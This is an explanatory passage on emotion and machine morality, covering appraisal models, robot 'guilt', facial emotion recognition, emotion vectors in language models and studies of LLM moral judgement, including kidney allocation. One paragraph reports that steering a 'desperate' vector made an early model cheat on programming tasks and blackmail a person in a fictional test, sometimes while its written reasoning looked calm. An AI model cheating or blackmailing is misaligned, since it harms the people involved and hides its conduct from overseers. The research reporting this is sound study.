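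Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch's model, EMA (2009), adds coping and the way emotions change over time. OCC mainly classifies one situation, whereas EMA represents a person's beliefs, goals and plans, and appraises them again whenever they change. Coping then changes those beliefs, goals or plans. If B learns that her brother could be a donor, she can act on that, and her distress may turn into hope. If she can do nothing, she may cope by deciding that she never really wanted the operation. Li and colleagues describe how a character in EMA can keep, adjust or abandon its goals in response to these appraisals.

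This is much more realistic, but it creates a problem for moral calculation. A patient who has given up hope may be less distressed than one still fighting for a kidney, but she needs the kidney just as much. A machine that counts only current distress will favour people who haven't yet resigned themselves. EMA at least lets a designer see why the distress fell.

### Artificial guilt

Ronald Arkin sees robots' lack of anger and fear as an advantage in war, but he has also designed a kind of guilt for them. He and Patrick Ulam described it in *An Ethical Adaptor* (2009) as part of a control system for armed robots.

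Before an attack, the system estimates the harm to civilians and their property. If the actual harm is worse than the estimate, the system increases a number called guilt. Each class of weapon has a threshold, and when guilt reaches it, the robot may no longer use that class. The robot loses its most destructive weapons first. Guilt can't fall during a mission, so the robot can't regain a weapon by waiting.

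Suppose each unexpected civilian death adds 25 points, and the thresholds are 30 for bombs, 60 for missiles and 100 for all weapons. After two such deaths, the robot has 50 points and can't use bombs. After a third, it can't use missiles either, and after a fourth, it can't use any weapon.

Arkin and Ulam's guilt value is a control variable, a stored number that changes what the robot is allowed to do. The robot would behave the same way if a programmer renamed the variable `restriction_level`. Human guilt is unpleasant, and it makes people apologise, try to repair the damage and dwell on what they did. It also makes them more careful after causing harm, which is the only effect the variable copies.

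That effect is worth copying. If an attack does more damage than the system predicted, its predictions are probably unreliable in that place, so it makes sense to take away the weapons that do the most harm when a prediction is wrong. But the mechanism works only after somebody has been hurt, and only if the robot receives an accurate casualty count. It also ignores harm that the system predicted correctly. If the robot predicts that an attack will kill three civilians and three die, its guilt level stays the same, so other rules are needed to determine whether the attack was acceptable.

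### What a face reveals

Neither appraisal rules nor artificial guilt can show that a particular patient is frightened now. Companies sell software that tries to, usually by analysing the patient's face. According to *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships*, the common programs use a coding system that divides facial expressions into 46 "action units", each corresponding to particular muscles. Version 8 of one program, FaceReader, detects 20 of these units and maps combinations of them to six emotions and a neutral state. For example, it classifies the combination of raised inner eyebrows, lowered brows and turned-down lip corners as sadness.

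Reading emotions from faces works only if people who feel an emotion usually make the matching face (reliability) and people who don't feel it usually don't (specificity). *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence for both. The largest analysis it cites, by Duran and Fernández-Dols, combined 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in only 22% of emotional events, with a range of 11% to 35% across emotions. The correlation between the intensity of the face and a measure of the emotion was weak, averaging 0.31.

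Things other than emotion also affect our facial expressions. In one study, only 8 of 55 winning judo fighters smiled in the way psychologists associate with real happiness, and all eight were interacting with somebody at the time. Lisa Feldman Barrett, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, says that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl when concentrating.

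Specificity matters at least as much, but most studies don't report how often people make a face without feeling the emotion. Suppose that 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients are afraid, and that 22% of the frightened patients and 5% of the others make a fearful face. Software that read every face perfectly would flag 22 frightened patients and 45 others, so only about a third of the patients it flagged would be afraid. It would also miss 78 of the 100 frightened patients.

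People seem to be better than this at reading faces, partly because experimenters often make the task easier by showing them a posed photograph and a short list of emotions to choose from. When Carroll and Russell added a story about the situation, participants called scowling faces "determined" or "puzzled" and gasping faces "pained". Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpret the face that Western psychologists call fearful as a threat. Even professional actors don't stick to the standard faces. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* found moderate reliability and specificity for only three of 13 emotions (fear, happiness and surprise) when actors responded to detailed scenarios.

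Body sensors can't yet reliably identify which emotion a person feels. Barrett and colleagues report that skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, can go up, go down or stay the same in anger. Studies often find bodily or brain patterns that separate one emotion from another, but other studies don't find the same patterns. Voice software measures features such as pitch, loudness and speed, which are better indicators of how worked up somebody is than of whether the feeling is pleasant.

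Some researchers are more optimistic about faces. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* recorded how people in North America, Europe and Japan reacted to 2,185 videos. Their average facial reaction to a video predicted their average feelings about it very well. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* suggests that sensitive cameras might detect patterns that people miss. If so, Barrett's figures for the standard faces would underestimate what software could eventually learn. But the video study found that individuals varied a great deal, so average reactions could be enough for a film studio studying its audience but not for a hospital that needs to know how one patient feels.

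### Recent tests of accuracy

In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could recognise emotions from people's faces during live conversation. Twenty people aged 22 to 90 each had two conversations with a humanoid robot and then reported how they felt. The software's results matched their reports 23.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. It mostly detected disgust and anger, while the users mostly said they were happy, calm or attentive. Dragut and colleagues think people put on a "poker face" when they concentrate on talking to a machine.

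A language model that analysed the users' words did better, at 45%. It recognised 12 of the 14 cases of happiness but hardly any cases of people feeling calm or attentive. When somebody told a frightening story from the past, it tended to label them as frightened now. Users reported happiness after 14 of the 40 conversations, so a program that always answered "happiness" would have scored 35%, only 10 percentage points below the language model and well above the face reader.

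These users could at least say how they felt, though people sometimes misreport their feelings. Many tests instead compare the software with other people's opinions. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, 2026) used 2,500 computer-generated portraits that four psychology experts had each rated for 40 emotions. The experts agreed little on most of these emotions. Hallmen also found that a model could score below or above the experts' agreement with one another, depending on how the researcher extracted its answer. But a generated portrait has no feelings, so a high score can show only that a model rates faces the way experts do.

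Software also recognises some emotions better than others. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* compared three AI models with people. People correctly identified 76% of positive gestures and 77% of negative ones. The best model identified 85% of the positive gestures, but the three models identified only 51% to 59% of the negative ones, so a hospital that used them would be worst at noticing patients who were suffering.

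### Whose feelings the software gets wrong

Software can be accurate on average and still perform poorly on a particular group. In *Faces or Models?*, Wang (2026) tested five freely available models on 2,052 photographs of 171 adults, each posing six expressions. All five were 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points less accurate on people aged 69 and over than on people aged 19 to 31. Human raters were also less accurate on the older faces, by 8.6 points, so part of the gap seems to come from the faces themselves, perhaps because older people varied more in how they posed some of the expressions.

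The models' mistakes depended on their training data. Those trained on one large collection of photographs labelled older people's neutral faces as sad or angry 62% of the time. Those trained on another collection tended to miss older people's fear, disgust and anger. So if patient B were 75, one program might mistake her neutral expression for distress, and another might miss her fear.

The gap looks partly fixable. When Wang retrained only the models' final step, which assigns the emotion, on photographs of older people, the gap shrank to 4 points or less. But these photographs came from the same studio collection as the test, and everyone in them was posing. A model that learned to recognise an older person's posed fear might still miss real fear.

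Gender and culture matter as well as age. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) found that a huge set of internet images contained associations between men and anger, women and happiness, and older people and negative emotions such as anger and disgust. These associations were fairly weak, but a model trained on the images could learn them. *Feeling Machines* (Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues, 2025) notes that people in Japan tend to express emotion subtly and to discourage open anger, so a system designed for expressive Americans could easily classify a distressed Japanese patient as fine.

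### When people perform for the machine

Preschool children can already hide their feelings. In an experiment by Pamela Cole, which Barrett and colleagues describe, children who expected a reward received a beautifully wrapped package containing something disappointing, such as broken sunglasses. They smiled and said thank you in front of the adult who had given it to them.

A machine that rewards an emotion gives people a reason to fake it. Suppose the kidney program adds as many as 8 years to a patient's score for a frightened face. If only B looks terrified, she scores 14 + 8 = 22 and beats A, who has 20. Once A's family finds out how the program works, A looks terrified too and wins by 28 to 22. When everybody performs, the fear score no longer distinguishes frightened patients from the rest, and patients who can't act, don't know the rule or are too proud to beg lose out. Better cameras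 wouldn't help, because the software would already be reading the faked expressions correctly.

Employers can cause the same problem on purpose. Journalists reported in 2021 that a Chinese subsidiary of Canon had installed office cameras that let workers into rooms only if they smiled. Even if the cameras detected smiles perfectly, the company couldn't tell from a smile whether an employee was happy or just wanted to enter the room.

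### The EU's ban at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act forbids companies to sell or use AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety purposes. One reason is that workers and pupils can't easily refuse to be watched. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

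The Act's preamble also gives scientific reasons: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues had identified the same three shortcomings in the research.

The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret both the ban and its exceptions narrowly. The ban covers inferences from biometric data such as faces, voices and heartbeats, so software that analyses only the wording of an employee's emails falls outside it. Pain and tiredness count as physical states, not emotions, so a system can still check whether a pilot is falling asleep. But an employer can't justify monitoring everybody's stress levels as a safety measure.

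A hospital that read its nurses' faces to see who was unhappy would therefore break the law. The ban doesn't stop it from reading patients' faces, although the Act treats emotion recognition outside the banned settings as high-risk. In 2022, before the Act passed, Microsoft withdrew a feature that inferred emotions from faces, partly because scientists don't agree on what emotions are.

### Is a rough estimate better than none?

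Barrett and colleagues argue that what a face means depends heavily on the situation. This suggests using both kinds of model together. If B has just lost her chance of a kidney, a program can use that fact to estimate that she is probably distressed, then adjust the estimate based on her face. In the study of professional actors, people's judgements of a face also changed when they knew the scenario.

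Nurses can't ask babies or people with severe dementia to rate their pain, so they score signs such as facial expression, crying and restlessness. These scores are inexact, but waiting for exact ones would leave a lot of pain untreated.

Whether a designer can improve an estimate depends on what is wrong with it. A sharper camera helps if the signal is poor, and training on older faces may help if the software works poorly for older people. Neither helps if the designer's theory is wrong, such as the belief that a scowl always means anger, or if patients have learned to fake their expressions. In those cases, more data may only increase the machine's confidence in wrong estimates.

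How a hospital uses the software matters just as much as how accurate it is. In the hospital with 1,000 patients, the software flagged 67 people, of whom 22 were frightened. If a nurse spends two minutes with each of the 67, she will find those 22 in a little over two hours, including some whom nobody would otherwise have noticed. If the hospital instead moves all 67 up the queue for a kidney, it puts 45 people who weren't afraid ahead of 78 who were.

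## Emotion and moral judgement in language models

A large language model can estimate how patient B feels from a message she types to the hospital, without the list of her goals and standards that the designer of an appraisal model must supply. Language models learn about emotion from text, and what they learn affects their choices as well as their estimates of people's feelings.

### Why a text predictor represents emotions

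Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text, most of it written by people. Suppose a woman in a story has just lost her chance of a kidney, and the doctor asks if she has any questions. She might ask who made the decision if she is angry, or say nothing if she has given up. A model that tracks her emotion will predict what comes next better than one that doesn't, so training favours internal patterns that represent emotions, even though no programmer wrote them in.

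Developers then train the model to write the replies of a helpful assistant, such as Anthropic's Claude. They can't specify how the assistant should behave in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. Similarly, patterns that the model first used to predict what angry customers and guilty characters would do can affect what the assistant does.

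### From stories to emotion vectors

As a language model processes text, it produces a long list of numbers for each token at each stage of its calculation. These numbers are its activations, and an emotion vector is a direction in them that corresponds to an emotion concept. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They worked as follows:

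1. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate".
2. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels each emotion. With 100 topics and 12 stories per topic, this made 1,200 stories for each emotion, or about 205,000 in total.
3. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations for each emotion, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear.
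4. They subtracted the average across all the emotions.
5. They removed the main patterns that also appeared when the model processed emotionally neutral text.

The central step is the subtraction:

v(afraid) = average activation for "afraid" stories − average activation across all emotions

Suppose the activations were only two numbers long, and averaged (4, 7) for the "afraid" stories and (4, 3) across all emotions. Subtracting the second average from the first would give the vector (0, 4). The first number becomes zero because it is the same for every emotion, and might only indicate that the text is a short story. The second is higher when somebody is afraid. To measure fear in a new text, the researchers calculate how far the model's activations point in this vector's direction.

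The stories alone can't show that the vectors represent emotions, because the vectors might instead be picking up stock phrases that the model uses when it writes about fear, for example. So Sofroniew and colleagues tested the vectors on a large collection of other documents, and found that each one was most active on passages that illustrated its emotion. They also wrote messages that suggested an emotion without naming it, such as one from someone whose dog had died that morning, and the matching vectors became active.

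In another test, the researchers varied the dose in a message from a user who said they had taken Tylenol, a common painkiller, for back pain. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. The rest of the wording stayed the same, so the vectors' activity must have depended on what the dose meant.

The vectors are also arranged roughly as people would expect. Fear is close to anxiety, and joy and sadness point in opposite directions. The main dimension along which the vectors vary correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this especially surprising, since much simpler language software might show a similar arrangement.

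### Whose emotion is it?

It would be a mistake for a hospital to read a patient's feelings directly from these vectors. In one example, a user says they feel great after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector is more active than when the dose is 1,000 mg, even while the model is still processing the user's cheerful words. The vector seems to represent how alarming the situation is, which is useful to know, rather than how the user feels.

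The activity of the vectors also changes when the assistant's turn begins. Across eight messages where a suitable reply would differ in tone from the user's message, activity at the end of the message had almost no correlation (0.11) with activity just before the reply. The activity just before the reply predicted the reply's emotional tone much better. When the model writes a story, the same vectors track the characters' emotions.

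Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign that the assistant has a lasting emotional state stored in continuous activity. The vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current words or the next few. The model can still use earlier parts of the conversation, so it could track an emotion over time that way.

### Changing the model's choices

A vector might be active without having any effect. To test for an effect, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities, drawn from a list of 64 that ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. Each pair appeared in both orders, which made 4,032 comparisons. The researchers used the results to give each activity an Elo score, a rating used in chess that rises with a win and falls with a loss.

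They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured its emotion vectors. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high Elo scores, with a correlation of 0.71. The correlation for the "hostile" vector was −0.74.

These correlations don't prove that the vectors influence the choice, so the researchers also tried steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations. They did this while the model processed half of the activities, and left the other half alone. Adding the "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that gained 212 points would win about 77% of its comparisons with an activity that previously had the same score, and one that lost 303 would win about 15%. Across the 35 vectors they tried, those with stronger correlations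 also had stronger effects.

This is good evidence that the vectors can affect what the model chooses. It's weaker evidence of how much they normally affect its choices, because the added vector was large, at half the size of the model's typical activations. The model was also only stating preferences between short descriptions.

Anthropic also reports that adding the "desperate" vector to an early, unreleased version of the model made it more likely to cheat on impossible programming tasks and to blackmail somebody in a fictional office, which it did 22% of the time by default. Adding the "calm" vector made both less likely. In some cases the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more while its written reasoning stayed composed, so a person who read only the text might have noticed nothing wrong.

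Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotion" for behaviour shaped by an internal representation of an emotion. They do not claim that the model feels anything. Functional emotion complicates Arkin's case for unemotional robot soldiers, because a robot built on a language model may have learned from people how desperate characters behave.

Anthropic suggests monitoring the vectors as an early warning. It also warns against training a model to hide its emotional expressions, since the model might keep the representations and learn only to conceal them. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, later training made the "gloomy" and "reflective" vectors more active and the "enthusiastic" vector less active.

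One company's study of its own model needs independent support. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) provides some for a related claim about moral concepts. The researchers applied a similar method of averaging and subtraction to 14 models whose inner workings anyone can examine. They looked for five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) and checked the resulting vectors against online posts that people had labelled. The models already separated the five concerns after learning to predict text, before being trained as assistants, and adding the vectors changed their moral answers in predictable ways. So models seem to learn usable patterns for both emotion and morality from human writing.

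### Is this emotion?

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that Anthropic's results fall short of functional emotion. They think an emotion must serve two functions, and that the evidence for each is mixed. Their objection doesn't depend on the model lacking a body or conscious feelings.

One job of emotion is to interpret a situation. The same event can frighten one person and excite another, depending on what it means to them. Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude detects emotional significance flexibly, somewhat as people do. But the brain's pattern of activity in fear varies between people and occasions, so they think a consistent "afraid" vector looks more like the learned meaning of a word than a state of fear.

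That objection is fair against anyone who treats the vector as proof of a distinct emotional state. Still, the vector's consistency comes partly from the method. Averaging 1,200 stories produces a single vector however much the stories differ, just as averaging very different brain scans could produce a single pattern for human fear. Researchers would have to look at individual cases to find out how much the model's "fear" varies.

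Emotion's other function is to reorganise how a person thinks and acts. A frightened person's attention narrows, their decisions speed up and their body gets ready to move, and these changes last until the danger passes. Goldenberg and Gross say that nothing similar happens in Claude, because the model runs the same fixed sequence of calculations for every token. On their account, the emotion vectors change the output in the same way as any other information in the conversation.

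I think this part of the critique goes further than the evidence. The sequence of calculations is fixed, but language models have a mechanism, also called attention, that sets how much each earlier token affects the current one. This depends on the activations, so adding a fear vector could give threatening words more influence. A model that reasons in writing before it answers could also decide faster by writing less. Researchers could measure both effects. Goldenberg and Gross's point about duration is stronger, because Sofroniew and colleagues themselves found that the vectors are mostly short-lived.

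Goldenberg and Gross would accept that a language model had emotions if its emotion-like states caused lasting changes of this kind across several parts of its processing. They already accept that groups of people have emotions, even though a group, like a language model, has no single body.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) takes a position between the two. It accepts that current models have a limited but real form of functional emotion, but denies that they have emotional character. The idea of emotional character comes from Aristotle, who thought a good person reliably feels the right emotion, towards the right people and to the right degree. For someone who has to trust a machine's moral decisions, whether it has this character is probably a more useful question than whether its internal states count as emotions. A model whose "desperate" vector rises after a few failed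 attempts at a programming task, and which then cheats, lacks the steadiness Aristotle described.

### Scores on emotional-intelligence tests

Language models do very well on written tests of emotional knowledge. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Proficient in Solving and Creating Emotional Intelligence Tests*, gave six models five standard tests. In one question, a colleague steals Michael's idea and gets the praise for it, and the test-taker must choose what Michael should do. The best answer is to talk to his superior, and one of the wrong answers is to steal an idea back. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies.

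Some of the questions may have been in the models' training text. But the researchers also had ChatGPT write new versions of the tests, and the 467 people who took the old and new versions found them about equally difficult. A model that had only memorised the answers probably couldn't have written comparable tests.

These tests measure whether somebody knows how people typically feel and what usually helps, and each question supplies all the relevant facts and a short list of answers. In a hospital, somebody has to find out what a particular patient feels, and she may say very little. Even somebody who knows a lot about grief can fail to notice that she is grieving. In Dragut and colleagues' robot experiment, the language model misjudged its users' feelings more often than not.

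### Adding an emotion to a moral case

A model that recognises emotions might give them the wrong weight in a moral judgement. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) uses 4,678 short descriptions of disputed behaviour from a forum where people ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The researchers used a language model to add a positive emotion to one copy of each description and a negative emotion to another. For example, a person who bought a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter did so "feeling joy" in one copy and "feeling remorse" in the other. The researchers used 12 emotions and never explained why the person felt them.

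Seven language models then rated each version from 1 (a clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable). For most models, positive emotions raised the ratings and negative emotions lowered them. Qwen-3-8B, a fairly small model, was the most sensitive. Its ratings rose by an average of 1.21 points with a positive emotion and fell by 1.15 with a negative one. The ratings from GPT-5.1, a much more capable model, rose by 0.12 and fell by 0.24.

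Increases and decreases can cancel out in an average, though. Negative emotions raised Qwen-3-30B's ratings by only 0.15 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.75, so many individual ratings must have changed a good deal. GPT-5.1 was steadier by this measure too, with a standard deviation of about 0.8.

Some of the changes may have been reasonable, because the emotion belongs to the person being judged and can reveal their motive. If a father cuts off his daughter's internet access "out of anger", that may be worse than doing it "out of love". Remorse made the models more lenient even though it is unpleasant, while relief tended to make them harsher. Saim and Jiang suggest that the models treat remorse as a sign that somebody recognises they did wrong, and relief as a sign that they expected to get into trouble. A human judge might reason in the same way.

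A second experiment makes this defence harder to maintain. Saim and Jiang used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups of four that differed by only a few words. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. All four claims in a group received the same emotion, so the emotion gave the models no good reason to prefer the unreasonable ones. The worst result came from Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, which still ended up rating the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in 20% of groups when the emotion was negative. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash reversed the order in 3% or 4% of groups.

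Most of the models raised their ratings when a positive emotion was added and lowered them when a negative one was, but only one of four human annotators did the same. The annotators rated 100 of the forum cases, and their average was 3.82 without an added emotion, 4.02 with a positive one and 4.07 with a negative one. Four people are far too few to generalize from, and they disagreed considerably. With negative emotions, one annotator's average rose by 0.85 points and another's fell by 0.26.

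In another experiment, both models and people responded to emotion. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which somebody could break a moral rule to prevent harm. In one, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that kidnapped them. The researchers made the suffering more vivid, with details such as "terrified screams", but kept the actions and their consequences the same. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The 132 people surveyed on 20 of the dilemmas became more willing by about 10 points.

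The two results may differ because Saim and Jiang added a feeling to the person who acted, whereas Sauter and Schirmer described the feelings of those affected. Perhaps people care about a victim's terror but don't automatically approve of an act because the person who did it was cheerful. That would be sensible, and a designer would want a machine to make the same distinction. Nobody has yet tested this explanation with both kinds of emotion in the same cases.

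Sauter and Schirmer also found that a model can agree with people about the plain version of a dilemma but respond differently from them when the details change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the survey on half of the plain cases, but the effect of vivid suffering on its answers was only weakly correlated with the effect on people's (0.20). An older and smaller model, OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, matched the survey on just 35% of the plain cases but had a correlation of 0.61. These correlations are rough because there were so few dilemmas. Still, a hospital that had tested a model only on unemotional descriptions wouldn't know how the model would respond to a letter from a terrified patient.

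The same researchers made a model more or less sensitive to such details by steering its activations. This gives designers some control, but somebody would have to decide how sensitive the model should be.

### Language models and the kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave language models nearly the same problem as the one about patients A and B. The patients differed in traits such as age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The researchers compared the models' choices with those of people who had answered the same questions in earlier surveys.

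The models nearly always agreed with people when one patient was better placed on every trait, but differed when the traits conflicted. People generally cared more about age than about drinking, but might still choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the patient who rarely drank. These models behaved as if they had strict ranks like those in Sweeney's conscience calculator, although nobody designed them to rank one trait above all others.

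Most people favoured the patient with more dependents, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the patient with fewer, so it would have counted patient B's young child against her. The patients' profiles didn't mention fear or any other feeling, so the experiment didn't test how much weight the models would give to feelings.

The researchers also let people and models flip a coin instead of choosing. People used the coin in all kinds of cases, but the models hardly ever did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. In the Penn State news article *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), Hosseini says people choose the coin "perhaps because they don't want to accept agency".

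If he is right, some of the human indecision may be a way to avoid responsibility, and a machine needn't copy it. Consistency also has advantages, since two patients with the same profile should get the same treatment on Monday and on Friday. But it can exaggerate a small preference. If 55% of people would choose patient A and 45% would choose patient B, a model that always picks the majority's choice gives A the kidney every time. In the survey without a coin, people made the less popular choice 17% of the time, while the models made it 0.2% to 6% of the time.

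Further training helped somewhat. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. After training, the best of them, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 77% of those people's other decisions, up from 58%. A decision tree, a much simpler program that asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the patients, reached 78% with the same data. The trained models also began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

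All the models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may weigh the traits better. A hospital would need to repeat the comparison with the model it planned to use.

### Stronger biases than people's

Language models can also exaggerate human biases. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, compared several models with people on moral dilemmas. Many people think it is worse to cause harm by acting than to allow equal harm by doing nothing. The models leaned towards doing nothing even more strongly than people did.

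Most of the models also tended to answer "no", whatever the question was. For example, a model may answer "no" both when a doctor asks whether she should tell a patient's family about a mistake and when she asks whether she should keep it from them. The two answers recommend opposite actions, although the facts are the same. People in the experiments didn't share this bias.

Both biases may come from the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, since they were weaker or absent in the models the researchers tested without it. If so, developers may be able to correct them. Until they do, anyone who uses a model for moral advice should ask the question both ways.

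### Acceptable answers and moral reasons

In many of these experiments, researchers judged a model by whether its answers matched people's. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 studies of language models' ethical abilities published between 2020 and 2025. They think the field emphasises such verdicts too much and the reasoning behind them too little.

Haas, the philosopher Joshua May and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence in a 2026 article in *Nature*. According to UAB Reporter (2026), May's university news site, a model performs well if it produces morally appropriate answers, and is competent if it bases those answers on morally relevant considerations. The distinction matters because a competent model is more likely to keep giving good answers in untested cases. Many people already prefer AI's moral reasoning to that of a newspaper's ethics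 columnist, but May thinks it is too early to call this expertise.

Haas and colleagues propose several kinds of test:

- **New cases.** Models have already seen most published dilemmas and the commentary on them, so researchers need cases that no model has come across. One of theirs involves artificial insemination within a family, which makes a baby's father also its half-brother. This looks a little like incest, but a model that condemned it as incest would be reacting to the resemblance.
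- **The same case in different forms.** Some models have given opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to pick from a list or reply in their own words. A competent model's verdict shouldn't depend on the format.
- **Changes that matter and changes that don't.** Lying to your wife is normally wrong, but usually not if you are planning a surprise party for her. Lying on a Tuesday is no better than lying on a Monday. A competent model should respond to the party and ignore the day.

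A hospital could apply the last of these to patient B. If it has decided that fear should count, the model's recommendation should sometimes change when B's fear does, but never because she has moved to a different room. A model that failed would not be using the reasons the hospital intended. Passing wouldn't prove that the model understands fear, since a simple formula with a term for fear would pass too.

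*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) shows how much models' results can depend on the choice of test. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, the researchers first used standard cases from published collections, and the models generally did better than non-experts. GPT-4o scored higher on four of five measures. The researchers then wrote new cases that mixed morally important facts with irrelevant details and avoided loaded words that would give the answer away. On these cases, several models did significantly worse than people, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much worse at identifying the important facts than it had been on the standard cases.

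The standard cases apparently made the task easier by leaving out irrelevant details. A patient's real file contains test results, old addresses, notes from a dozen appointments, and a single line saying that she cries before each treatment. A model has to pick out that line before it can give her fear any weight.

May doesn't think current models are morally competent, though he says future ones might be. Even with a very good test, people in different cultures would disagree about some of the answers. In some countries, for example, families expect a doctor to tell them about a fatal illness before telling the patient, while in others patients would regard that as a betrayal. Haas and colleagues think researchers may need separate tests for different cultures, and somebody in each culture would have to say which considerations ought to count.

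## Asking people

A hospital that doesn't trust a formula, a camera or a language model to weigh patient B's fear can ask people instead. It could ask three quite different things:

- how somebody feels, for example by having B rate her fear from 0 to 10
- what people judge right in sample cases, so that a machine can apply their standards to real patients
- what to do in the case at hand, which means deferring the decision to a person

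The right person to ask depends on the question. B knows more about her fear than anyone else, but she wants the kidney, so she isn't a neutral judge of how much the fear should count. Members of the public have less at stake, but they have never met her. A transplant doctor knows the case well but may have only ten minutes to decide it.

### Inferring weights from choices

In preference elicitation, researchers ask people to choose between cases, then infer from those choices how much weight they give each consideration. Researchers infer the weights because people can rarely state them. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney. Many said that weighing priorities and adding them together was closest to what they did. They could say which priorities mattered more, but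 not by how much.

The usual method works backwards from choices:

1. Researchers describe two patients by a few features, such as years of life gained and number of children, and ask who should get the kidney.
2. They repeat this with many pairs, so that each feature sometimes favours one patient and sometimes the other.
3. They assume that the person gives each patient a score, which is a weighted sum of the features.
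4. They assume that the further apart the scores are, the more reliably the person chooses the patient with the higher one.
5. A program searches for the weights that would make the person's actual choices most probable.

In symbols, the score of patient A is:

S(A) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the value of the first feature, β₁ is the weight on it, and so on. The probability of choosing A over B is:

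P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S(A) − S(B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%.

Imagine that one volunteer has judged hundreds of pairs. When two patients differ only in that one would gain 5 more years, she picks that patient 73% of the time, so 5 years are worth 1 point and each year is worth 0.2. When they differ only in that one is acutely afraid, she picks the frightened patient 60% of the time, which makes fear worth 0.4. She picks a patient with a young child over one without 62% of the time, which makes the child worth 0.5. (In a real survey, most pairs differ in several features at once, so the program has to fit all the weights together.) Her weights give these scores:

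| | Years of life | Acute fear | Young child | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 20 × 0.2 = 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Patient B | 14 × 0.2 = 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.7 |

A leads by 0.3, so the model predicts that she would choose A about 57% of the time.

Dividing 0.4 by 0.2 shows that she treats acute fear as worth 2 years of life. Earlier attempts at moral arithmetic had no good way to get this number. But the number measures only how much one volunteer thinks fear should count, and somebody still has to find out whether B is afraid.

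### Machines built from people's answers

The Moral Machine was the largest survey of this kind. Edmond Awad and colleagues built a website where visitors decided whether a driverless car should swerve or continue when either choice would kill somebody, and published the results in 2018. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* describes data from 1.3 million respondents in 233 countries and territories, who saw 13 scenarios each. According to *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, the characters in the scenarios differed in sex, age, fitness and social status, and some were animals. The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

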